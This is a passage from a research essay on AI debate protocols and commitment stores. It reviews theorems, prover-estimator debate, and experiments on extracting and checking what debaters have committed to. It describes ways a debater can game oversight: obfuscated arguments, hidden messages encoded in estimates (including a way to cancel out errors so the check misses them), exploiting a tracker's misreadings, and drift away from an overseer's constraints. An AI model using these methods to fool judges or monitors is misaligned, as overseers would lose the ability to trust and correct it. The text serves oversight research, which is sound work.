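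The result depends only on what the players said. If the patched code returns a null value when the disk is full, but B doesn't know this, nobody attacks move 5 and A wins. The theorem still holds in this case, even though the program crashes.

One condition is that the players have made every relevant counterargument their own statements support, but they can easily miss one. Suppose A says early on that f divides by whatever number it receives, and later says that the patched code replaces null values with zero. Together, these statements imply that f will divide by zero. If B doesn't notice, A is still winning, even though its own statements contradict its position. A commitment store could help by putting the two statements side by side.

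A rule that keeps the store consistent can also cause trouble. Prakken constructs a case in which a player has a winning argument but can't make it. In terms of the patch, it goes roughly like this:

1. A says that every caller checks because an automatic checker approved them all.
2. B asks why A believes the checker approved them all. Instead of answering, A gives a different reason, which is that the developers reviewed every caller by hand.
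3. B argues that f isn't ready for release, because the checker did not approve every caller.
4. A wants to reply that this doesn't matter, because the developers reviewed f by hand.

In Prakken's formal version, A's reply accepts B's premise that the checker did not approve every caller. But A's earlier statement that the checker approved every caller is still in A's store, so the consistency rule forbids the reply. In the stricter versions of Prakken's game, A can't withdraw the earlier statement either, because players may make only moves that could change who is winning. Prakken leaves open whether more freedom to retract would solve the problem in his most permissive game. A designer who requires consistency should at least let a debater withdraw an old statement whenever it conflicts with a new one.

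### How many rounds does the truth need?

Theorems about debate include a correct answer, which the dialogue games leave out. In the framework of Kovařík and Carey, two debaters who know the facts each choose an answer and then take turns presenting arguments to a judge. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero whenever both debaters play as well as possible.

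The theorems concern a simple version of debate in which the answer is a number from 0 to 1 and each argument reveals one true fact. The judge starts with reasonable expectations about the facts, updates them correctly after each argument, and favors the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate. The judge doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal one fact rather than another.

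If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because the debater who benefits from the truth can reveal all of them without help. With ten callers and ten rounds, A can show the judge that every caller checks for null values.

The guarantee no longer holds when an N-round debate has N + 1 relevant facts. Suppose all ten callers check, but the debate has only nine rounds. A shows the judge nine of them, while B talks about something irrelevant. The judge has to guess about the tenth. If the judge expects only one caller in a hundred to check, the judge will estimate a 1% chance that the patch is safe, which is an error of 0.99. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error can reach 1, the maximum.

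The judge's expectations in this example are unusually bad, but reasonable expectations don't always help. Suppose ten switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number are on. After seeing nine switches, the judge still has to put the probability at one half. Neither debater can reveal all ten in nine rounds, so both do best by answering one half, and the error is always one half.

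B can also use up A's turns. In another construction, B reveals an unlikely problem, and A has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. For example, B might show that f can run in a rare mode that skips its checks, and A would then have to show that another function does the checks in that mode. In a more elaborate version, A needs several turns for each one of B's.

Other questions are much easier to debate. If each fact matters at most half as much as the one before, the judge can be nearly right long before hearing everything. In a version where each argument reveals one bit of one fact, the judge's error is at most about 1/16 of the range of possible answers after 16 rounds, and at most about 1/1000 after 100. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, both sides do best by presenting their strongest evidence, and speaking last gives no advantage. The judge's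 error then depends on how much more unpresented evidence one side has than the other.

Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from their results. If reversing the order of speakers greatly changes the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. An overseer can run this test without knowing the right answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a judge with a strong bias might give the same wrong verdict in either order.

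### What the PSPACE result assumes

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory. Without debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that the judge can check.

A game with 100 switches shows how this works. The question is whether there is a setting of the first switch such that, for every setting of the second, there is a setting of the third, and so on, that makes a machine work. Alice, who says yes, and Bob, who says no, take turns setting the switches, with Alice setting the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones. The judge then checks whether the machine works.

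Alice can make the machine work if the answer is yes, and Bob can make it fail if the answer is no, whatever settings the other chooses. The judge checks only one of the more than 10^30 possible switch combinations, but that check is good evidence about the rest because each debater had every opportunity to reach a combination that suited its side.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Both debaters play perfectly. To set the first switch correctly, Alice may have to consider an astronomical number of combinations.
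- The judge makes no mistake in the final check.
- A switch stays where a debater put it.

The last of these is the simplest form of commitment. If Alice could move the first switch after seeing Bob's reply, or explain that by "on" she had meant "off", she could win with the wrong answer. Unlike a switch setting, a sentence about an iceberg can be reinterpreted. Questioning copies of the debaters can extend the result to the harder class NEXP, again assuming the debaters play perfectly.

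### A false step that neither side can find

Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can break an argument into many steps so that one of them must be false, but neither side can tell which. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in December 2020 and called such an argument an obfuscated argument. It came up in OpenAI's experiments with people, where the dishonest debaters may not have known where their own mistakes were.

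*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Let x be a 600-digit product of two large primes. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. In one version of her argument, she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false.

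Bob knows that at least one claim is false, because a fast test shows that x isn't prime. But the test doesn't give the factors, and a widely used form of encryption depends on nobody knowing a fast way to find them. The rules require him to pick one range to dispute, so he has to guess. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing right six times is one in a million, and narrowing the search to a single number would take about 300 rounds.

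In this example, the judge could run the test, but arguments about physics or large programs seldom have one. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he says, "There is a mistake here, but I can't find it," because a dishonest Bob could say that about any sound argument that was long enough.

A perfect commitment record doesn't help Bob. Alice's ten claims are precise, she never changes them, and copies of her would repeat them exactly. The record contains the false claim, and her claims contradict the value of x, but the only way to show which claim is false is to find the factor.

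In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, Alice writes out the whole argument, which helps only if the argument is short enough.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Bob an easier task. He no longer has to find the false claim, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. In outline, with a few simplifications, the protocol goes like this:

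1. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim holds, given the answers to the subclaims.
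4. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of answers.
5. The protocol picks one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule to see whether the claim holds. If Alice called his earlier estimate too low, she scores 1 minus that estimate if the claim holds, and loses the estimate if it doesn't. The scores are reversed if she called it too high. Bob gets the opposite of her score.
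6. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and the debate continues from step 2. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

The possible reward grows from round to round. To see why, suppose the patch is safe and Alice says so, but Bob dishonestly puts the probability at 0.2. Alice says this is too low and offers her subclaims. If Bob's new estimates imply that the patch is safe with probability 0.9, she gains 0.7 on average, before any scaling. If he instead lowers his estimates to match his first answer, at least one of them must also be wrong, and Alice can pursue it. Eventually he must either contradict himself or face the human judge. Because later rewards are larger, Alice's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

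If Alice is dishonest about the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He thus gives each of her claims a probability of 0.9, and his estimates imply that x isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, it will be off by about 0.01. She can't earn much by pointing to errors this small.

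### When an argument is too delicate

Bob can also spread his doubts against an honest prover, slightly lowering the probability of each subclaim to cast serious doubt on a true conclusion. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

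Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. If eight of 12 studies are favorable, the drug loses its majority when two of those eight turn out to be wrong. If the two are chosen at random, each favorable study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, the claim that all ten callers check for null values is false if even one doesn't. If that caller is chosen at random, each has a 10% chance of failing, but the conclusion is again certain to change, so ρ is 10.

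The difference matters for training. In the older kind of debate, with six rounds and ten subclaims per round, a Bob who guesses would catch a flaw about once in a million debates, which is too rare for a model to learn much from. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4, but a million if ρ is 10.

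The protocol will reject a correct argument if it is unstable and Alice has no stable alternative. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it rules out many arguments about software, where one bad function can break the whole program. Alice could look for a more stable argument, such as a set of overlapping tests that would reveal most failures even if a few tests were poor. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for less exact questions.

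The main theorem guarantees that an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least a certain average reward, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. It also guarantees that, whatever strategy a prover uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. Lying therefore doesn't increase a prover's reward on average, although the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability didn't support the theorem.

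The theorem is less practical than it sounds:

- The limit on Bob's computing power includes a factor that multiplies by eight with every extra subclaim in a round. It is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Yet the protocol offers the greatest savings when an argument has many subclaims and depends little on each.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. It constructs him with a procedure that needs to know the true answers.
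- The guarantee for a fully trained prover requires its conditions to hold almost always. To guarantee 95% accuracy with six rounds and a ρ of 4, the prover's ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of its argument may each fail on at most one question in about 1.6 million.

These are sufficient conditions, so the protocol could work well without meeting them. Experiments would have to show that.

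### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover had to break the claim that a particular answer was right into subclaims, the estimator gave probabilities for them, and a stronger model judged the last subclaims. Most of the experiments used a one-billion-parameter Llama model as both prover and estimator.

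Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either, though the largest had only 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a result of small scale: rewards that favor honesty in theory don't necessarily make a model honest in practice. But they also list model size as a limitation, and a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model supports the simpler explanation that the prover couldn't break a claim into relevant parts, which it has to do whatever the rewards are. The first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, the next had little to do with the first, and the estimator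 kept answering close to 50%. The abstract says that the agents came to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover barely changed during training, so it can't have learned to do that.

The experiment also differed from the protocol in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, not to win, and kept the debates shallow. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test the protocol's defense against obfuscation. The result suggests that the training may be hard, but it is weak evidence about what much larger models could do.

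Their plans for future work would make the protocol more like a dialogue game. They propose limiting subclaims to a few types, such as quoting evidence or stating that one claim implies another, with required fields for each. The theorem assumes a fixed rule that links each claim to its subclaims, but in ordinary language somebody has to state that link. If it entered the prover's commitment store as an assertion, as "if every caller checks, the patch is safe" did earlier, the other side could attack it when the subclaims were irrelevant to the claim.

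### Right answers with a hidden message

A debater who gives the right answer can still choose how to argue for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland et al., September 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater says so, but it can choose evidence that also suggests the damage resulted from neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

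The formal analysis covers the 2023 protocol for uncertain human judgments, in which debater A estimates how likely each step is to come out one way and debater B accepts or disputes the estimate. The protocol is also called "debate with cross-examination", but the debaters ask copies of each other only for random numbers, which determine how each accepted step comes out. They don't ask the copies what a claim meant.

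A can send its message by, for example, raising every estimate slightly to suggest "yes" and lowering every estimate slightly to suggest "no". In the least sensitive case considered, A can shift each estimate by up to 0.04 percentage points without much effect on the outcome. If A would otherwise win 90% of the time, it will win between 88.7% and 91.3% of the time. At that rate, ignoring constant factors, A would need around six million steps to convey most of one yes-or-no answer.

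That is very slow, but these protocols are meant for calculations too long for a person to follow. Arguments in ordinary language may leave much more room for hidden messages, since a debater can choose its words and examples as well as its numbers. The theorems don't cover such arguments, and Holland and colleagues report no experiments with language models.

Under the check for persistent errors, B can object to a series of estimates, and A loses if the estimates differ too much on average from human judgments. An honest A with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an A that keeps pushing its estimates in the same direction wins less than 1% of the time. By the paper's figures, this guarantee adds to the original rules only if the series covers more than 256 steps.

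The check holds A to its past estimates, so the record of them is in effect a commitment store for numbers. But it catches only errors that accumulate. A could presumably evade it by raising its estimates on odd-numbered steps and lowering them on even-numbered ones to signal "yes", and doing the reverse to signal "no". The errors would cancel out in the average, but a reader who knew the pattern could still decode the message.

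### Which conditions could a commitment store help secure?

A commitment store can help with conditions about what the parties have said, such as whether an earlier choice still binds a debater. The theorems about truth depend mainly on the debaters' ability to find flaws and the judge's ability to recognize them, which a commitment store can't provide.

| Result | Conditions a store could help secure | Conditions it could not |
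|---|---|---|
| The dialogue ends (Parsons and colleagues) | No agent repeats a move | Each agent has a finite list of facts |
| The winner matches the arguments left standing (Prakken) | The players have made every relevant counterargument that their statements support | The dialogue is finite, and neither side concedes or retracts anything |
| N rounds are enough for N facts (Kovařík and Carey) | None, because the debaters can only reveal true facts | Both debaters play perfectly, and the judge updates correctly |
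| Debate can settle any question in PSPACE (Irving and colleagues) | A choice stays fixed once a debater has made it | Both debaters play perfectly, and the judge gets the final check right |
| Honest answers pay in prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Bob's earlier estimates stay on record, and so does the link between each claim and its subclaims | The prover can answer every subclaim, its argument is stable, and training finds the right strategies |
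| A check on past estimates limits hidden messages (Holland and colleagues) | A's earlier estimates stay on record | A's errors all point the same way, and the judge can collect enough human judgments |

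## Can the record of commitments be kept accurately in ordinary language?

A commitment store helps a judge only if its entries are accurate. So far, A has made statements that are easy to record, such as "every caller checks for null values". A language model is more likely to write something like "The team that fixed last year's crash went through the callers, and they all handle nulls now, which is why it can't fail that way again."

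Before any rule about retraction or burdens can apply, a person or a program has to turn that sentence into entries. I will call whoever does this the tracker. The work takes six steps:

| Step | What the tracker has to do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Split the turn into statements | List everything A asserted, including that there was a crash last year | Missing something A took for granted |
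| Classify each one as a move | See that "they all handle nulls" is a reason for the last clause | Reading "which is why" as the challenge "why?" |
| Resolve references | Work out that "they" means the callers and "it" the program | Recording that the team handles nulls |
| Compare wordings | Decide whether "handle nulls" means "check for null values" | Merging the two, although a caller could handle a null by recovering from the crash |
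| Update the store | When A later says "all right, except f", replace the old statement with a narrower one | Keeping both statements, or deleting both |
| Test for contradiction | Compare the new entries with everything already there | Missing a conflict that involves three statements |

### From a sentence to an entry

Models are good at splitting plain factual text into separate statements. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 statements that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, 97% made sense on their own, and the model had left out only three.

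Arguments are harder to split into separate assertions than encyclopedia-style answers. *TriQua* (2026) lists the usual errors as lost context, ambiguity, splitting too finely and changing the meaning. For example, if a tracker splits "if every caller checks, the patch is safe" into two assertions, it records A as committed to both halves of the conditional, though A asserted neither.

In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tell their extractor to list what a speaker takes for granted as well. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it should extract one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew. People don't fully agree on such lists either. Three linguistics students edited lists drafted by a model, and on average, only 75% of the claims in either of two students' final lists appeared in both. They would probably have agreed less if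 they hadn't started from the same draft.

Zheng and colleagues stress that speakers also commit themselves to what their words imply in context. If A says "we found no caller that skips the check", most people will assume that A looked at every caller. A tracker that stays close to A's words will miss this commitment, while one that includes it will record something A can plausibly deny having said.

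Classifying moves went much worse. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 utterances, about ten for each of the six moves in Prakken's list. The models labeled about two thirds correctly (a micro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.67), and their macro-F1 was 0.60 to 0.62. Many of their errors came from confusing "why" with "question". Leaving "why" out of the test raised GPT-4o's score to between 0.76 and 0.78.

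The instructions may have contributed to the poor results. They define a "why" as a demand for justification, but also tell the model to label every sentence containing the word "why" as a "why" and all other questions as a "question". "How do you know that every caller checks?" is therefore a "why" under the definition but a "question" under the labelling rule. The models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) are also old, and newer ones may do much better.

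This confusion is harmless under Prakken's common effect rules, because neither move changes a store. It matters more in the specification proposed earlier for debates with commitment stores, where a debater that ignores a "why" loses the assertion at issue. If the tracker mistakes a request for information for a "why", A can lose a claim that nobody challenged.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) compares wordings by having a model reduce each turn of a conversation to triples, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". A program then processes the triples by fixed rules. It converts phrases to lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and merges two subjects if their similarity is at least 0.80. In one example, a chatbot says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and, three turns later, that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program matches "metabolic rate" with "metabolism",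 finds that only one of the statements contains a negation, and reports a contradiction.

The same example shows how easily such rules can lead to a wrong result. In between, the chatbot says that carbohydrates are a preferred fuel source, which contradicts nothing. The program scores this turn 0.55 for logic. Shil and Samui describe the turn as passing, but under their own rules, any turn below 0.60 fails.

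### Pairs are not enough

A tracker can't certify that a record is consistent just by comparing each new statement with each old one. For example, "every caller checks", "f is a caller" and "f doesn't check" can't all be true, although any two of them can. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that much larger sets can have the same property.

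A record of 40 statements contains 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. To avoid checking every combination, He and colleagues ask a language model whether a whole group of statements is consistent, then keep dividing the group to find the smallest part that conflicts. Finding a three-statement conflict among 40 would take very roughly 16 questions if the model always judged correctly, but real models make mistakes, especially about large groups.

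False alarms multiply too, as *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, a consistent record of 40 statements will produce about eight false alarms. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a detector that relied only on a standard test of whether one sentence contradicts another caught 82% of the self-contradictions in legal documents, but nearly two thirds of the passages it flagged contained no contradiction. Combining this detector with a language model judge gave 92% accuracy.

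### How errors accumulate

Suppose a tracker handles 95% of statements correctly from start to finish, and its errors are independent. The chance that a record of 40 statements is entirely right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. On average, two entries will be wrong.

| Accuracy per statement | 10 statements all right | 40 statements all right | 100 statements all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
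| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Even 95% is demanding. With six steps, each would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

Real errors tend to cluster. A tracker that misreads "it" in the second turn may misread it in every later turn. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes perfect records more common, but the flawed records contain more errors. It also matters which entries are wrong. If the verdict depends on only five of the 40 entries, the chance that all five are right is 77%. But the debaters choose which five matter, and they can choose after seeing the record.

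### Checking commitments with a solver

Once the statements are in a formal language, a program called a solver can test for contradictions by determining whether they can all be true together. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used solvers to keep a model's answers consistent with each other.

They wrote 390 case files, each with a set of premises about a situation such as a meeting schedule. Of these, 120 dealt with relations between things, 100 with times and capacities, 80 with policies and rules, and 90 deliberately left information out. A model answered about five related questions at a time, saying whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them or remained unknown. After each answer, the method goes through four steps:

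1. Extraction: the model turns its answer into a formula. If it said that the statement follows, the statement becomes a commitment. If it said that the premises contradict the statement, the denial does. "Unknown" adds nothing.
2. Test: the solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far can be true together.
3. Finding the conflict: if they can't, the solver picks out a smaller group of commitments that already conflict with the premises.
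4. Repair: the model sees that group and changes its latest answer, weakens the new commitment or withdraws earlier ones. The program prefers whichever repair withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. After two failed attempts, it drops the new commitment and records "unknown".

In one example, a model answers that two meetings can overlap, and later that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity. The premises imply that these two meetings would exceed that capacity if they overlapped. The solver finds the conflict, and the model changes its first answer to "unknown".

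The next table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five models that Salla and colleagues tested most fully.

| Method | Share of answer sets that were consistent | Share of answers that were right | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer each question directly | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Take the majority of 20 attempts | 0.63 | 0.86 | 2.75 |
| Solver check, with "unknown" as the fallback | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
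| Solver check and repair | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.55 |

The average share of consistent sets across all five models rose from 0.52 to 0.91. The models did not achieve this by saying "unknown" more often, which would have been an easy way to avoid contradictions.

The improvement in consistency is large, but a consistent set can still contain wrong answers. If 85% of answers are right and the errors are independent, all five answers in a set will be right only 44% of the time. The consistency score also relies on the same extraction step as the method, so it doesn't count contradictions lost in that step.

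In a manual check, extraction was correct in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the domain. Most failures came from complicated nested premises or multi-step reasoning. Salla and colleagues consider these failures fairly harmless because the program falls back on "unknown". They would be harmful in a debate, because an assertion that never reaches the store doesn't bind the debater who made it.

The repair step also suits an assistant better than a debater. The judge needs to know if A contradicts itself, and a program that silently repairs A's position would hide the contradiction. A dialogue game could use the first three steps and replace the fourth with a requirement that A resolve the conflict.

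### Why formal premises are the easy case

Each case file comes with its premises already in formal language, and each question supplies the statement at issue, so the extractor mostly has to mark that statement as true or false. For A's sentence about last year's crash, the tracker would first have to choose a vocabulary. It might need separate terms for handling a null and checking for one, and it would have to decide whether "now" matters.

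People find it hard to record exactly what even a single English sentence means. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed two collections used to test translation from English into logic. In each collection, about 42% of the reference translations they checked were wrong. The English had more than one defensible translation in 18% of the entries from one collection and 51% from the other.

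A solver can't compensate for this. When Brunello and colleagues ran one on the original formulas in the first collection, its conclusions differed from the published answers 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. After they corrected the reference formulas, the best of three models matched them for 74% of entries in one collection and 86% in the other. That model had a list of the logical terms to use, which a tracker in a live debate would not have. The three models were fairly small or old, so the best current ones probably do better, but no model can find a single right translation of an ambiguous sentence.

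### Contradictions between turns

VISTA splits each turn of a conversation into claims, then uses a model, rather than formal logic, to compare each claim with a reference text and with a store of claims from earlier turns. Lewis and colleagues tested how well it finds contradictions on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier one by the same speaker. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of contradictions that a method finds with the share of its flagged contradictions that are real.

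| Model | Stored claims | Stored claims and full dialogue | Full dialogue, no stored claims | One overall judgment of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

Adding the dialogue improved every model's score by 9 to 61 points. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the reason with an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. These claims could be about two different brothers if read in a list, but the conversation makes it obvious that they are about the same one.

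Removing the stored claims while keeping the dialogue lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Llama by more than 20 points each, but GPT-5's by only one. GPT-5 did best when it simply read the dialogue and gave a verdict. Llama's 67 in the last column is misleading because it accused nearly everyone. A strong model may therefore not need a store to notice a contradiction, but it can still use one to show a weaker judge where the contradiction is.

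VISTA's store also differs from a commitment store in that it discards factual claims that lack evidence, while keeping claims the model has verified, opinions, and other unverifiable claims. Overseers especially need a record of the unsupported claims, since a debater may contradict them later.

### Changes of mind and false alarms

A tracker also has to tell a contradiction from a legitimate change of mind. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) proposes a four-part benchmark for this. The first part would test whether a system notices, without prompting, that a speaker has reversed an earlier position. For example, Caroline says she would never move back to Europe and, 13 sessions later, says she is applying for jobs in Stockholm. The system should flag this, but not "I miss Sweden sometimes" or a reversal that the speaker openly acknowledges. The second part would test whether a system can catch a draft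 message that contradicts the record. The third would ask for the current version of a fact that has changed, along with its history, and the fourth would deal with sensitive information.

Panda has run only the second part, on 161 draft messages. Each misleading draft in the table looked like a contradiction but wasn't one.

| What the model could read | GPT-4o: contradictions caught | GPT-4o: misleading drafts wrongly flagged | Claude: contradictions caught | Claude: misleading drafts wrongly flagged |
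|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft alone | 71% | 10% | 34% | 5% |
| Passages found by a search | 97% | 43% | 92% | 26% |
| The whole conversation | 95% | 63% | 95% | 8% |
| Only the passages that settle the matter | 100% | 58% | 100% | 50% |

Given only the decisive passages, both models flagged every contradiction, but they also flagged at least half of the harmless cases that resembled one. Claude needed the rest of the conversation to classify these correctly. A commitment store also holds statements without their context, so it should refer back to the transcript rather than replace it.

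A memory system sold by Panda's company wrongly flagged only 2% of the misleading drafts but caught only 42% of the contradictions. The test had only 38 contradictions, so all these percentages are rough. GPT-4o caught 71% of the contradictions without seeing any record, so many could be detected from the wording of the drafts alone.

How the test was built may be more informative than the scores. Human reviewers started with 74 drafts that were supposed to contradict the record and that software and a model had already screened. They rejected 36, often because the evidence didn't clearly state what the draft was supposed to contradict.

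Even a good detector's flags will often be wrong when contradictions are rare. Claude flagged 5% of ordinary, consistent drafts when given the whole conversation. If five of every 100 new statements in a debate contradicted the record, a tracker this accurate would catch nearly all five and wrongly flag about five others.

### Who should keep the record?

The debaters know best what they meant, but each benefits if the record binds only the other side. In PERSUASIO, each model decided for itself whether it had conceded. *TRACE* (2026) argues that something outside the disputants, such as a judge, a ledger of evidence or a formal checker, should decide the verdict.

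The judge is the natural choice to keep the record, but is weaker than the debaters by design. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a single flawed turn. In some flawed turns, the speaker contradicted an earlier claim by changing a qualifier. The models had to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Their skill varied widely, and none of four rewritten prompts brought one mid-ranked model up to the level of its predecessor. Weaker models also labelled far too many flaws "evasion". As record keepers, they might accuse an honest debater of dodging questions and miss the other side's contradiction.

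A separate model used to keep the record can be stronger than the judge and has no side to defend. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) uses a similar separation for interactive stories. One model only tells the story, and a fixed procedure makes separate model calls to update a list of facts and check each turn against it. The first violation ends the story, which would be far too harsh for a debate with this many false alarms.

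The choice of model for the tracker may also matter. In Tang and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. If the debaters are models from different companies, a tracker built on one debater's model might record that debater's commitments more accurately.

It seems best to have a separate model draft the entries and both debaters check them. After each turn, the tracker would list the new entries next to the sentences they came from. A has a reason to object to any entry that binds it unfairly, and B has a reason to point out missing commitments. If the debaters caught four out of five errors, accuracy per statement would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chance of a perfect 40-statement record from 13% to 67%. To keep the debaters from stalling with repeated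 complaints, the designer could allow one correction per entry and let the judge settle it from the quoted sentence.

Debaters could also write a numbered list of their claims and label their own moves, which would remove most of the first two steps. But the judge would then have to ignore anything in the prose that wasn't on the list. Otherwise A could persuade the judge with the prose while committing to very little in the list.

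### How a debater could exploit the tracker

The arithmetic above assumes that errors are accidental. A debater that trains against a tracker will learn which phrasings the tracker misreads, and may come to use them most when the truth would weaken its case. These phrasings can be deliberately ambiguous, but a tracker can misread precise sentences too.

PERSUASIO, for example, discards a new claim if a model judges it "semantically similar" to one already in the speaker's store. A could first say that nearly every caller checks for null values, then tell the judge that every caller does. If the tracker treats the second claim as a repetition, it records only the first, weaker claim, which B's discovery about f doesn't contradict. To prevent this, the tracker should merge two statements only if each implies the other.

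SKG-Eval excludes everything in a very low-scoring turn from later contradiction checks, so that bad content doesn't corrupt the record. This is sensible for grading chatbots, but a debater could make an awkward admission in a rambling, irrelevant turn and later contradict it without SKG-Eval flagging the contradiction.

If the tracker settles conflicts by keeping the latest statement, a debater can win them by speaking last. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) considers a similar attack, in which a compromised agent can add claims to a shared memory but not alter old ones. The memory records each claim's author and date. The paper finds that passing on all the conflicting claims works better than passing on only the top-ranked one.

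A debater can also use the tracker against its opponent. Suppose A says that all direct callers check, and B replies, "You've told us that all callers check, but f doesn't." If the tracker treats the two wordings as the same claim, A will appear to contradict itself as soon as it agrees about f. A flag should therefore not count against A by itself. It should only let B demand that A resolve the apparent conflict, and the judge should see both of A's original sentences.

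## How do models drift from what they have said?

An accurate commitment store would show what A said about the callers, but A might not stick to it. Drift is a change over a dialogue in what a model asserts, or in what it means by its words, when no explicit retraction or new reason accounts for the change. A dishonest debater may drift on purpose. Chatbots also drift when nobody has given them a side to defend, and tests from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often.

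### Five kinds of drift

In a silent reversal, a model contradicts something it said earlier without saying so. For example, A says at the start that every caller checks for null values. When B later suggests an extra safeguard, A agrees that it would be useful "since some callers don't check".

A model can also give in to pressure without a new reason. A says that f checks for null values, and B replies, "No, it doesn't." A repeats its claim, B says, "I'm telling you, it doesn't," and A apologizes and agrees. A has retracted its claim openly, but it hasn't justified the change, because B gave it no evidence.

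A model can keep using a term but change what it means by it. Suppose A says that a patch is safe, and everyone takes this to mean that it won't crash the program. When B produces a crash report, A answers that the patch is still safe because no data was lost.

In a long dialogue, a model may stop applying an earlier constraint. For example, an overseer tells model A at the start not to change function f, because another company maintains it. After thirty turns about other functions, A proposes adding a check to f.

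Finally, a model's confidence can rise without new support. Suppose A says that a patch is probably safe because it passed its tests. B questions this three times, and each time A cites the same tests. A then concludes that the patch is certainly safe.

| Kind of drift | Would a commitment store detect it? | What else the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reversal | Yes, if the tracker sees that the statements conflict | Nothing |
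| Yielding without a new reason | In part: it shows the retraction and what B had said by then | A way to decide whether B gave a reason |
| Change of meaning | No, because the recorded sentence stays the same | Definitions, or answers from separate copies |
| Lost constraint | Yes, if the constraint is on record and the tracker checks proposals against it | The overseer's instructions as part of the context |
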